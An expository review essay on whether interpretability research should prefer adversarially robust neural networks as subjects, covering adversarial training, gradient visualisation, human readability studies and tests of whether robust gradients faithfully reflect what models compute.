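# Whether interpretability research should prefer adversarially robust models as subjects

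## Robust models, standard models and the choice between them

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. A network is adversarially robust if its output stays stable when somebody makes small changes to the input to cause a mistake. Engineers have mostly wanted robustness for security, but researchers who train image classifiers to be robust have noticed that the internal workings of these networks also tend to look clearer. Some of them conclude that interpretability research should study robust networks. Most networks in use have had no such training, though, so a description that is right about a robust network could be wrong about an ordinary one. Whether the clarity is worth that risk depends on what the description is for.

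### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave to GoogLeNet, an image classifier, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They worked out whether raising each input value slightly would increase or decrease the classifier's loss, which measures how wrong its output is. They then moved every value by 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record, in whichever direction increased the loss. People still see a panda in the altered picture, but the classifier labels it a gibbon (caption in the survey *Adversarial Examples*, 2017).

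Such a small change can matter because the input has so many values. If a unit computes a weighted sum of *n* inputs, an attacker who adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one raises the sum by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. Nobody sees a change of ε in one value, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the changes all raise the sum. Random noise of the same size changes the sum much less because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for this arithmetic to explain their weakness. The cause is still disputed, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (Bereska, 2024) lists five competing theories. Two are directly relevant to interpretability. One is that networks rely on non-robust features, which are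 patterns that predict the label on ordinary inputs but that a small change can flip. The other is that features overlap inside the network and the attacker exploits the overlap.

A model can be robust to some changes in its input and fragile to others, so calling it robust means little without stating the threat model, which is the set S of changes δ that an attacker may add to an input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, choose S for images so that it captures which images people see as similar. Under the L∞ norm, no single value may change by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate most of it in a few pixels. Other researchers let the attacker rotate or shift the image, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness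 May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, point out that the right set depends on the domain. Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, lets the attacker shift the vectors into which a language model first converts each token (a word or a piece of one). A robust model is therefore one trained to keep its outputs stable under a stated threat model, and a standard model is one trained without that requirement.

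Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss low. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside that average. Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective as one problem nested in another. The inner problem belongs to the attacker, who takes an input *x* with label *y* and picks the permitted change δ that makes the loss *L* largest:

$$L_{\text{worst}}(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

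The outer problem belongs to training, which picks the weights that make the average of these worst losses, taken over the data distribution D, as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L_{\text{worst}}(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

For a deep network nobody knows how to find the exact maximum, so an algorithm approximates it by projected gradient ascent (the literature usually writes PGD, for projected gradient descent, because descending the negative of the loss comes to the same thing):

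$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The algorithm starts at a random point within the permitted changes. It computes how the loss varies with each input value and moves every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If the result falls outside the permitted set, the algorithm moves it to the nearest permitted point (the projection Π). After several rounds, perhaps ten, the training procedure updates the weights on the altered input under its original, correct label. Ten steps require roughly ten extra gradient computations per weight update, which account for much of the computation in adversarial training. The panda attack amounts to a single large step of the same kind.

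If the loss is low for every change in S, no permitted change fools the model, but this guarantees nothing about changes outside S. In practice, an attack approximates the maximum loss over S, so the guarantee is only as good as the attack. A network with misleading gradients can defeat a weak attack even though a stronger one would succeed. Elimadi therefore compares a one-step with a ten-step attack before accepting a model as robust.

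### What researchers look at

The input gradient is the derivative of a model's output, or of its loss, with respect to each input value. Plotted as an image, it shows which pixels would affect the result most if changed slightly. Projected gradient ascent uses this gradient to construct attacks, so training against those attacks is likely to change the image.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) frame feature visualisation as an optimisation problem. They choose component *i* of the network's internal activity *R*, start from a photograph or random noise *x*₀, and search for the change δ that makes *R*(*x*₀ + δ)ᵢ as large as possible. A person then tries to name what the resulting image shows.

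A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. Many researchers treat a feature, such as the presence of fur, as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. When there are more features than dimensions, these directions cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with each other. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) explains that activating one feature makes another appear active in proportion to the overlap between their directions. With five features spread evenly around a plane, neighbours lie 72 degrees apart, and activating one at strength 1 gives each neighbour a false reading of about 0.31. A network can learn thresholds that filter out these false readings while few features are active at once, but an attacker who slightly changes many overlapping features together can push the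 total interference past the threshold.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Elimadi, for instance, applies an SAE to 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and represents each token with about 32 features from a dictionary of 12,288.

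A circuit is a part of a network's computational graph that reproduces a given behaviour to a stated degree when researchers replace the rest. Suppose the behaviour is completing "Ann and Tom were at home, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Ann". Elimadi keeps the *k* highest-scoring connections at the values they have on such a sentence, sets all the others to their values on a version with the names swapped, and measures the model's preference *Y* for the right name over the wrong one. The share of the behaviour that the circuit recovers is then

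$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k) - Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupt})}$$

where "clean" and "corrupt" stand for the whole network running on the original and on the swapped sentence. A value of 1 means that the kept connections recover the full preference; a value of 0 means that they do no better than the swapped sentence.

### Legible and faithful

An explanation is legible if a person can easily recognise and describe what it shows, and faithful if it is true of what the model computes. An explanation can have either property without the other.

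Suppose that a standard classifier's score for "dog" depends partly on the shape of the ears and partly on a fine pixel pattern that people cannot see. Plain feature visualisation of the score produces an image that people cannot interpret. If a researcher adds a penalty for roughness to the optimisation, the image shows a recognisable floppy ear. But it no longer faithfully shows what the classifier relies on, because the penalty removes the fine pattern from the image while the network still uses it. Engstrom and colleagues note that regularising a visualisation may suppress useful features in this way. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that methods which build in expectations about how an explanation should look will hide predictive features that standard models use, and that explanations cannot be both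 meaningful to people and faithful to the model unless researchers also attend to how the model was trained.

An explanation can easily be faithful without being legible. The complete list of a network's weights is faithful but nearly useless to a reader, and the raw input gradient of a standard model is an exact derivative even when it looks like static. Circuit researchers use "faithfulness" more narrowly, for the recovered share *F*, which measures one kind of faithfulness for one behaviour.

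### The argument for robust subjects

Its advocates seldom set the argument out in steps, but it needs something like these four premises:

1. Robust models are more legible than standard ones.
2. What people read off a robust model is faithful to that model.
3. The internals of robust models are simpler, with less superposition and smaller circuits.
4. Findings about robust models carry over to standard models.

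Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, state a version of the legibility claim, that robust models tend to have more interpretable gradients. Engstrom and colleagues give a reason to expect this. People do not notice small changes to pixels, so training a model to ignore them pushes it towards the sort of features people use. This reasoning holds only to the extent that the threat model matches human perception. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) accordingly limits the claim to images and holds that adversarial training can make explanations worse for other kinds of data. Even for images, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, qualified the claim with "if this property were to be confirmed".

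The floppy ear shows that a legible picture is not necessarily faithful. The hope is that a robust model's pictures will be readable without a cosmetic penalty, so that the researcher has edited nothing out. That would remove one source of unfaithfulness, but the picture may still not capture how the model reaches its decisions.

The argument that robust models have simpler internals starts from interference between features. If adversarial attacks work by adding up many small overlaps between features, adversarial training should reduce those overlaps. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first drew the connection but was hesitant to speculate about how much of real adversarial vulnerability superposition explains. Elimadi also warns against equating simpler features with smaller circuits. A network might represent fewer features, or features that an SAE can reconstruct more easily, and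 still spread a given behaviour over many redundant or compensating pathways, so the circuit a researcher has to trace is no smaller.

The claim that findings from robust models carry over to standard models is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of why robust models are legible, which is that training has stopped them from relying on patterns that people cannot see. To the extent that this is right, robust models differ from standard models in exactly the respect that made standard models hard to read. Tsipras and colleagues hold that the best standard classifier and the best robust classifier for a task can learn fundamentally different features, even with unlimited data. Anyone who accepts the usual explanation therefore needs a separate argument for why any findings should transfer.

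### What "prefer" can mean

How much of this an advocate has to defend depends on what the research is for. Filan (2023), interviewing the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper, distinguished interpreting a model one has already trained from understanding what deep learning does in general. The same distinction applies to choosing which models to study, and a third possible aim is to change which models people deploy.

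A researcher may prefer robust models in order to learn how networks work in general. Bereska proposes such a programme, which would train robust and standard models on the same tasks, extract the computational structures of both, and compare them. This work requires legible models and faithful readings, and simple internals would make it easier. Findings from robust models need to carry over only weakly, because a mechanism found in them is a candidate to look for elsewhere, and learning that standard models lack it would also add to our knowledge of networks. Casper told Filan that he doubted the value of so much basic science, having seen no particularly remarkable progress from it since about 2017. If he was right, his doubt counts against general interpretability research on robust and standard models alike.

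Another option is to train robust models and deploy them, so that the model studied is the model used. Findings then don't have to carry over to a different model, though readings of the model still have to be faithful. This option also assumes that the drawbacks of robustness are acceptable, a premise missing from the list above. Tsipras and colleagues include among these drawbacks longer training, possibly a need for more data, and lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. They prove that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable in a simple constructed task. The option also requires a threat model that suits the domain, and a suitable one is less obvious for language than for photographs.

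The remaining use of a robust model is as a proxy for a standard one. Suppose a company wants to understand a standard model it has deployed, but its researchers cannot interpret it. They train a robust counterpart, interpret that, and draw conclusions about the original. This use requires findings to carry over in the strongest form, because the conclusions concern a particular feature or circuit in a particular network. The worry about misdescription is most serious here. Casper valued interpretability largely for finding faults that ordinary tests miss, such as Trojans, which are hidden behaviours that somebody plants in a model by tampering with its training data. If the deployed model contains a Trojan and adversarial training happens to weaken or remove it in the counterpart, the researchers could produce a legible explanation that is entirely faithful to the counterpart, and wrongly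 report that the deployed model is clean. They could not discover the mistake by checking the counterpart alone.

A carefully chosen robust counterpart can narrow the gap with the standard model. Elimadi starts both models from the same pretrained checkpoint and feeds them the same text in the same order, so neither the starting weights nor the data can explain a difference between them. The remaining differences come from adversarial training, so the robust model is informative about the standard one only where adversarial training has not changed the mechanism being studied.

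## Whether robust models are easier for people to read

The belief that robust models are easier to read started with pictures that researchers made from image classifiers and judged by eye. Later attempts to measure readability support a narrower version of the claim.

### Pictures of the gradient

Tsipras and colleagues trained classifiers on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and a reduced version of ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). In the reduced ImageNet, they merged related classes into broad ones such as "dog" and "bird". For each dataset, they compared a standard network with adversarially trained ones.

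The researchers drew the gradient of the loss with respect to the input pixels. The standard networks' gradients look like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks follow edges and other visible parts of the object. The researchers did no blurring or smoothing, which could have created the impression of shapes, but they did have to convert the gradients into images because some values are negative. For the colour photographs, they clipped values to within three standard deviations of the mean and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. For the digits, they coloured positive regions blue and negative regions red.

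Tsipras and colleagues also followed the gradient much further than an attacker normally would. They started from a test photograph and used projected gradient ascent to raise the loss. On the reduced ImageNet, they allowed a change with an L2 length of up to 40, whereas the attacker in training was limited to 1. The standard network's result looks like a noisy copy of the original photograph. The robust networks' results often look like members of another class, so their gradients stay readable far beyond the changes covered in training. They called these experiments "only exploratory", and the pictures don't show whether the network uses the visible edges.

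### Inverting a layer and visualising a unit

Engstrom and colleagues looked one step inside the network, at the penultimate layer, whose activations *R*(*x*) the last layer combines linearly into class scores. If these activations describe an image in terms that people would recognise, then two images with nearly the same activations ought to look alike. To check, they took a source photograph *x*₁ and an unrelated target photograph *x*₂, and searched for the change to the source that brings its activations as close as possible to the target's:

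$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta} \lVert R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\rVert_2$$

They ran this search for 10,000 gradient steps on a standard and a robust ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 50 layers. In the standard network, the activations come to match the target's while the picture still looks like the source, but in the robust network the picture comes to resemble the target. The search also works on the robust network when it starts from random noise, and when the target belongs to a class absent from the training data.

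One part of this comparison doesn't depend on human judgment. Engstrom and colleagues limited how much the source image could change and measured how close its activations came to the target image's. Small changes brought the activations close in the standard network, but in the robust network the activations came close only when the limit was much larger than the changes that network had been trained to resist. This is good evidence that it is hard to make an image match a distant image's activations in the robust layer, though a layer could have this property and still be hard for a person to read.

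The visualisations of single units used the plain objective described in the previous section, with 200 steps and no regulariser. The standard network's pictures often resemble the starting image or contain patterns that are hard to make out. For a given unit, the robust network's pictures show the same recognisable thing from different starting images, and it also appears in the test photographs that activate the unit most strongly. Two of the units were labelled "stripes" and "red limbs".

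Standard networks need regularisers for the same reason that the panda attack works. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels can raise the activation a great deal, so the search ends with an image of nothing recognisable. Regularisers make such patterns less useful to the search. Random jitter, for example, shifts the image by a few pixels before each step, so a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops working, while an ear still raises the activation. Other methods restrict the search to certain kinds of image or process the gradient after each step. Adversarial training has a similar effect because it reduces the network's own response to faint patterns, so plain gradient ascent has to make larger changes to the image.

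Engstrom and colleagues also compared their robust network with a standard one regularised with jitter and random rotations. For the standard network they chose VGG16, which they thought gave the best pictures among modern architectures, but they still found the robust network's pictures much easier to recognise. They chose many of the photographs and units at random, which reduces the risk that they showed only flattering cases. However, they judged their own pictures and knew which network had produced each one.

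The robust network in these experiments was also less accurate on unaltered images. Training against changes of L2 length 3 lowered its accuracy on the full ImageNet from 76.1% to 57.9%, while raising its accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 35.2%.

### Other routes to readable gradients

All these robust networks came from adversarial training, so the readable pictures could be a by-product of that one method. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust without any attacker. It takes a base network *f*, adds Gaussian noise *z* to the input many times and averages the outputs:

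$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+z)\right]$$

Averaging makes the output change slowly as the input changes, and this yields a guarantee. If the two highest average scores are *p*₁ and *p*₂, no change shorter than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

in the L2 norm can alter the predicted class, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the guaranteed length is about 0.64. Adversarial training of a large network offers no such guarantee.

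Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained to classify ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise added. They started from a photograph, picked an unrelated class and took 300 gradient steps to raise that class's score, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The resulting images visibly take on features of the chosen class. This also happens with an adversarially trained network, but not with a standard one. Images they synthesised from scratch often lacked overall coherence. A picture of a solar dish, for instance, contained several overlapping dishes.

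At σ = 1 the search tended to paint a single coherent object, while at σ = 0.25 it scattered parts of the object around the image. More noise also makes the classifier more robust and less accurate, but the scale of the noise may affect the pictures more than robustness does. Adversarially training the smoothed classifier gives much higher guaranteed accuracy, yet Kaur and colleagues saw no large difference in image quality.

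Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, proposed that robust models are interpretable because they are stable under random noise. They trained networks with a penalty on how much each unit's activation changes when random noise is added to the input, and report that these networks were more interpretable than adversarially trained ones. A VGG19 trained with this penalty classified only 13% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% after adversarial training. However, they measured interpretability with automated scores for heatmaps and did not ask people to read the heatmaps.

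Training a model to have gradients that match human perception also seems to make it more robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers this way and found that they became considerably more robust. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute such gradients to off-manifold robustness, which means that a model is stable under changes that move an image away from the set of natural-looking images. That would fit the results with noise, since random noise almost always makes a photograph look less natural.

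### How much robustness is enough

If readable gradients required strong robustness, getting them would mean a large loss of accuracy. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 against L∞ changes of four sizes. The smallest, 1/255, is a single step in an 8-bit colour value. They measured accuracy on unchanged images and under a ten-step attack.

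| Largest change in training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under attack of size 4/255 | Accuracy under attack of size 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (standard) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

Aggarwal and colleagues judged that the gradients of all four adversarially trained networks align well with the image, while the standard network's gradient looks noisy. Large attacks on the adversarially trained networks turned an image of a cat into a dog and one of a frog into a deer. This also happens with the network trained at 1/255, which loses no accuracy, although an attack of size 8/255 defeats it more than 95% of the time. Few people would call that network secure, yet it shares the property that researchers had attributed to robust models.

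Small CIFAR-10 images may be an easy case. Aggarwal and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs of birds and used each one to draw a box around the bird, counting a box as correct if it overlapped enough with one a person had drawn. The standard network placed 60.4% of the boxes correctly. Training against changes of size 0.5 raised this to 77.9%, but training against sizes 1 and 2 raised it only to 74.6% and 69.9%. Accuracy at naming the species fell with each increase in size, from 81.1% for the standard network to 78.7%, 75.9% and 70.0%.

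The best size seems to depend on what the researcher wants to see. The smallest of the three worked best for drawing boxes around birds. But *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) reports that images are easier to reconstruct from a network's activations when the network is more robust. In Kaur and colleagues' pictures, more noise also gave more coherent objects.

Much less is known about how the choice of norm affects legibility. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks under both L2 and L∞, and both kinds produced images that resemble another class. Their pictures can't show which norm gives the more legible network, because the limits on the two attacks weren't matched in size. On the reduced ImageNet, the L∞ attacker could change each of 150,528 values by 0.005, which adds up to an L2 length of about 1.9. The L2 attacker was limited to a length of 1 but could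 use all of it to change a single value from black to white. Both norms also restrict the attacker to small changes in pixel values, so these comparisons provide little evidence about threat models such as rotation, and none about text.

### What people can do with the pictures

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, included a standard and a robust ResNet-50 among the nine image networks they tested, to find out whether robustness makes a network easier for people to read. They sampled 84 units from each network because they estimated that testing every unit of GoogLeNet alone, about seven thousand, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000.

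In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, and had to say which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. The reference images were feature visualisations in one version of the task and natural exemplars (real photographs from the dataset) in the other. Guessing gives a score of 50%. The task tests more than whether a picture is recognisable, because a clear picture of the wrong thing would lead people to the wrong photograph.

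For each network and each version of the task, Zimmermann and colleagues recruited crowd workers until 63 had passed the attention checks. Each worker did 40 trials, so every unit got 30 answers. The whole experiment produced 76,000 usable responses.

With feature visualisations, people did better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one, and Zimmermann and colleagues call the increase "substantial and significant". In the same task, the robust network also scored significantly higher than every other network except GoogLeNet, an older network that is not robust. These results confirm, with outside viewers, part of what Engstrom and colleagues had observed themselves. The test was also fairly demanding, because Zimmermann and colleagues chose units at random from many layers and adjusted the visualisation procedure separately for each unit.

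With natural exemplars, robustness made little difference. People scored about 80% on all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. Even for the robust ResNet-50, real photographs helped people far more than visualisations did. Anyone with the dataset can therefore learn more about a unit by looking up the photographs that activate it than by training a robust network and visualising that. Exemplars can be ambiguous, however. A unit that detects feathers will bring up photographs of whole birds, and the viewer can't tell whether it responds to the feathers, the beak or the sky. Visualisations are supposed to isolate the relevant part, but in this experiment that didn't make up for how much harder they were to use.

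The experiment could have missed a small benefit in the exemplar task. Zimmermann and colleagues chose enough units to detect differences of about ten percentage points, the smallest they considered practically important. They took this figure from a pilot in which members of their laboratory compared GoogLeNet with the robust ResNet-50 and found a standardised difference (Cohen's *d*) of 0.67. The pilot could not isolate the effect of robustness, because the two networks differ in architecture as well as in training.

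People also had the easiest version of the task, because the new photographs came from the extremes of each unit's activation range. When Zimmermann and colleagues took the photographs from the 99th percentile instead, scores with visualisations dropped almost to chance. They tried this on the standard ResNet-50 and on one trained with a much larger dataset, but not on the robust one. The robust model's advantage may therefore hold only for the images that activate a unit most strongly, which are a small part of what the unit responds to.

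This is weak evidence for a general claim about robust models, because it covers only one robust network and doesn't show how the benefit varies with the norm or size of the perturbations used in training.

### Where the advantage appears

In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) compared more networks but used automated scores, because testing every combination with people would have been too expensive. They studied attribution maps, heatmaps of the pixels that count for or against a predicted label. They tested standard and robust versions of five architectures, using up to nine methods to make maps for 2,000 ImageNet photographs. One score is whether the hottest pixel lies inside a box a person drew around the object. A stricter score measures how well that box matches one derived from the heatmap.

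Robust networks did significantly better on both scores when the maps came from the input gradient, but the other maps showed no significant difference. Some of these other maps are made by covering or blurring parts of the image and watching the output change. Others, such as GradCAM, combine the activation maps of a late layer into a coarse heatmap, which looks much the same for a standard and a robust network on most photographs. Averaged across all ten networks, GradCAM met the stricter standard for 62% of the photographs, against 47% for the plain input gradient.

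Both scores reward maps that highlight the object, so they would penalise an accurate map of a network that relies on the background. Two other scores, meant to test whether the highlighted pixels affect the output, gave conflicting results about which networks were better. Nourelahi and colleagues traced the conflict to robust networks being generally less confident.

Two ResNet-50s trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images located objects better than the standard network but less well than the fully robust one. They also classified ImageNet slightly more accurately than the standard network, at 77.0% and 77.3% against 76.2%. As with the mildest training on CIFAR-10, part of the benefit came without a loss of accuracy.

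In both the automated scores and the human experiment, robustness improves pictures that researchers make by following gradients back to the pixels, but does little for real photographs or for heatmaps from late layers. One would expect this if adversarial training mainly removes the faint patterns that spoil a gradient. Researchers who rely on gradients or feature visualisation therefore have a good reason to prefer a robust image model, or at least a mildly adversarially trained one. Robustness does little to make exemplars easier to read, so researchers who work from them would need another reason to accept the loss of accuracy.

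## Whether readable gradients describe what the robust model computes

A gradient image can look right for reasons unrelated to how the network decides. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation, two methods that modify the gradient as it passes back through the network, produce sharp outlines of the object. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, cite a proof that these outlines are partial reconstructions of the input and have nothing to do with the decision. They therefore asked separately why robust networks' gradients look meaningful and whether those gradients are accurate.

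### Looking right and being right

Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel arrays, and researchers call this part the image manifold. Kim and colleagues measured an image's distance from the manifold by training a generative network to compress images into a short code and rebuild them. The rebuilt version π(*x*) lies on the network's approximation of the manifold, so the distance ‖*x* − π(*x*)‖₂ is small for natural-looking images. They then attacked standard and robust classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. On all three datasets, the attacked images stayed closer to the manifold when the classifier was robust, and training against stronger attacks brought them closer still. The attack adds the gradient's direction to the image, so if the result still looks natural, the gradient probably looks like part of an image too.

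Kim and colleagues conjecture that a standard classifier separates classes partly along directions in which the data hardly vary. Its decision boundary is then tilted and lies close to the data, so the shortest path across it leads off the data manifold. Adversarial training removes the tilt, so the shortest path leads towards the other class. They observed this in a two-dimensional toy problem.

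Kim and colleagues measured the accuracy of the maps with a test called remove and retrain. It replaces the pixels that a map ranks highest with a constant throughout the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images and records how far its accuracy falls. A good map should cause a large fall. The companion test, keep and retrain, replaces the lowest-ranked pixels instead, and a good map should cause only a small fall. They ran both tests on CIFAR-10, replacing between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and scored each map by its improvement over a random ranking.

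The scores rose with the strength of the attack used in training, except for the plain gradient of L2-trained networks under keep and retrain. Accuracy on unaltered images fell almost steadily as the scores rose. So robust gradients in this experiment were more informative as well as better looking, although the network was small and reached only 73.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training.

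### Comparing the brightest pixels with the darkest

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) combines the two halves of this test into one comparison. It checks an assumption people make whenever they look at the brightest parts of a gradient picture, that pixels with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction than those with smaller ones.

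Their procedure, DiffROAR, starts by training a network and ranking the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit (its score before the network converts scores to probabilities). It then makes two masked copies of the dataset. One keeps only the top *k* per cent of each image's pixels and sets the others to zero, and the other keeps only the bottom *k* per cent. Finally, it trains a new network of the same architecture on each copy and subtracts one test accuracy from the other:

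$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for predicting the label than those with the largest. Shah and colleagues used four benchmarks, including SVHN (photographed house numbers) and ImageNet-10 (80,000 photographs in ten broad classes), and averaged five runs for each setting.

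| Dataset | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | two hidden layers | positive for all *k* below 100% | positive for all *k* below 100%, and higher |
| Fashion-MNIST | two hidden layers | no better than random for most *k* | positive for all *k* below 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | negative for *k* below 40% | assumption holds reasonably well |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | negative for *k* below 40% | assumption holds reasonably well |

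On SVHN with 10% of the pixels kept, the robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30% higher than the standard one. On all four datasets, training against larger changes raised the score further. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern when they used gradients of the loss.

For standard ResNets, someone who studied the brightest part of the gradient map would have done better with the darkest. But DiffROAR doesn't directly measure what the original network used. Its accuracies come from newly trained networks, so a map can score well by finding pixels that carry information about the label, whether or not the original network relied on them. Shah and colleagues defend retraining by arguing that similar architectures tend to learn similar classifiers, and that a network trained on whole images may fail on masked ones simply because they look unfamiliar. Without retraining, they got qualitatively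 similar results, but less consistently across architectures. They accept that real photographs can't settle the question, since nobody knows which features the trained network uses.

### An image whose informative half is known

Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which it is known which part of each image determines the class. Each image consists of two 28-by-28 blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, contains the same square crossed by lines in both classes. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and their predictions almost never changed when the null block was blanked out, so they must be using the digit to decide the class.

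The standard networks' gradients were nonetheless large in both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients showed the digit but not the square. This is much better evidence of faithfulness than a retraining score, because Shah and colleagues could check the gradients against what the networks had been shown to use.

They attribute the standard networks' behaviour to feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image is also large where the informative part lies in other images. When they always put the digit in the top block, the standard networks' gradients were large only there.

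A still simpler dataset shows how leakage can arise. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which is also the label, and the other nine are zero. A classifier that adds up the first five numbers is always right, but its gradient is 1 for all five, even though only one holds the signal. Shah and colleagues proved that in very wide networks with one hidden layer, a classifier with the largest possible margin can have this gradient pattern, and the standard networks they trained had it too.

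If an attacker can change every number by up to 0.35, the classifier fails. When the signal is +1, subtracting 0.35 from each of the first five numbers turns their sum from 1 into −0.75. The classifier could withstand this attack by ignoring any number no larger than 0.35 in magnitude and counting only the excess. The signal would then still contribute 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3 under attack, and the other four numbers would contribute nothing. On a clean input, the gradient of this function is 1 for the number that holds the signal and 0 for the others. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained against this attack had gradients with the same pattern. Shah and colleagues leave open how adversarial training suppresses leakage in larger networks.

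The standard gradient in these examples correctly shows where a small change would shift the score. It is large in the null block because a small change there, such as the first trace of a digit, would have that effect. It misleads only people who take it to show which pixels produced the prediction. Adversarial training removes much of this extra sensitivity, so a robust model's gradient comes closer to showing which pixels produced the prediction.

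### Why the gradients look as they do

How much the look of a robust gradient can tell a reader depends on what causes it. One explanation is simply that the gradient comes to resemble the input. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, derive this for a linear classifier that answers yes or no according to the sign of ⟨*x*, *z*⟩, the sum of the input values weighted by *z*. To flip the answer, a change *e* has to push this sum past zero, which takes a shift of |⟨*x*, *z*⟩|. A change of a given length shifts the sum most when it points along *z*, and then shifts it by ‖*e*‖‖*z*‖. The shortest change that reaches the boundary therefore has length

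$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\delta|$$

where δ is the angle between *x* and *z*. Since *z* is also the gradient, the classifier is most robust at *x* when the gradient points along the image itself. Etmann and colleagues call the same quantity, computed with a network's gradient in place of *z*, the alignment.

They tested this on networks made robust by penalising large loss gradients. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both MNIST and ImageNet, though it levelled off on MNIST. For individual images, alignment and robustness were closely correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. The account therefore explains the trend across networks better than it explains individual images.

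Alignment is weak evidence of faithfulness. A linear classifier's gradient describes the classifier exactly, whether or not the gradient resembles the image, and a method that ignored the network and returned a copy of the input would have perfect alignment. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability. In an image of a digit on a black background, for instance, the background pixels are zero, so they add nothing to the inner product, even where the gradient correctly marks the absence of a stroke.

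Another of their measurements bears more directly on faithfulness. Near a given image, the difference between a network's scores for two classes is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. A gradient captures only the linear term. As the ImageNet networks became more robust, the linear term's share of the two rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85, so the gradient left less of the score difference unexplained. On MNIST, however, the share fell.

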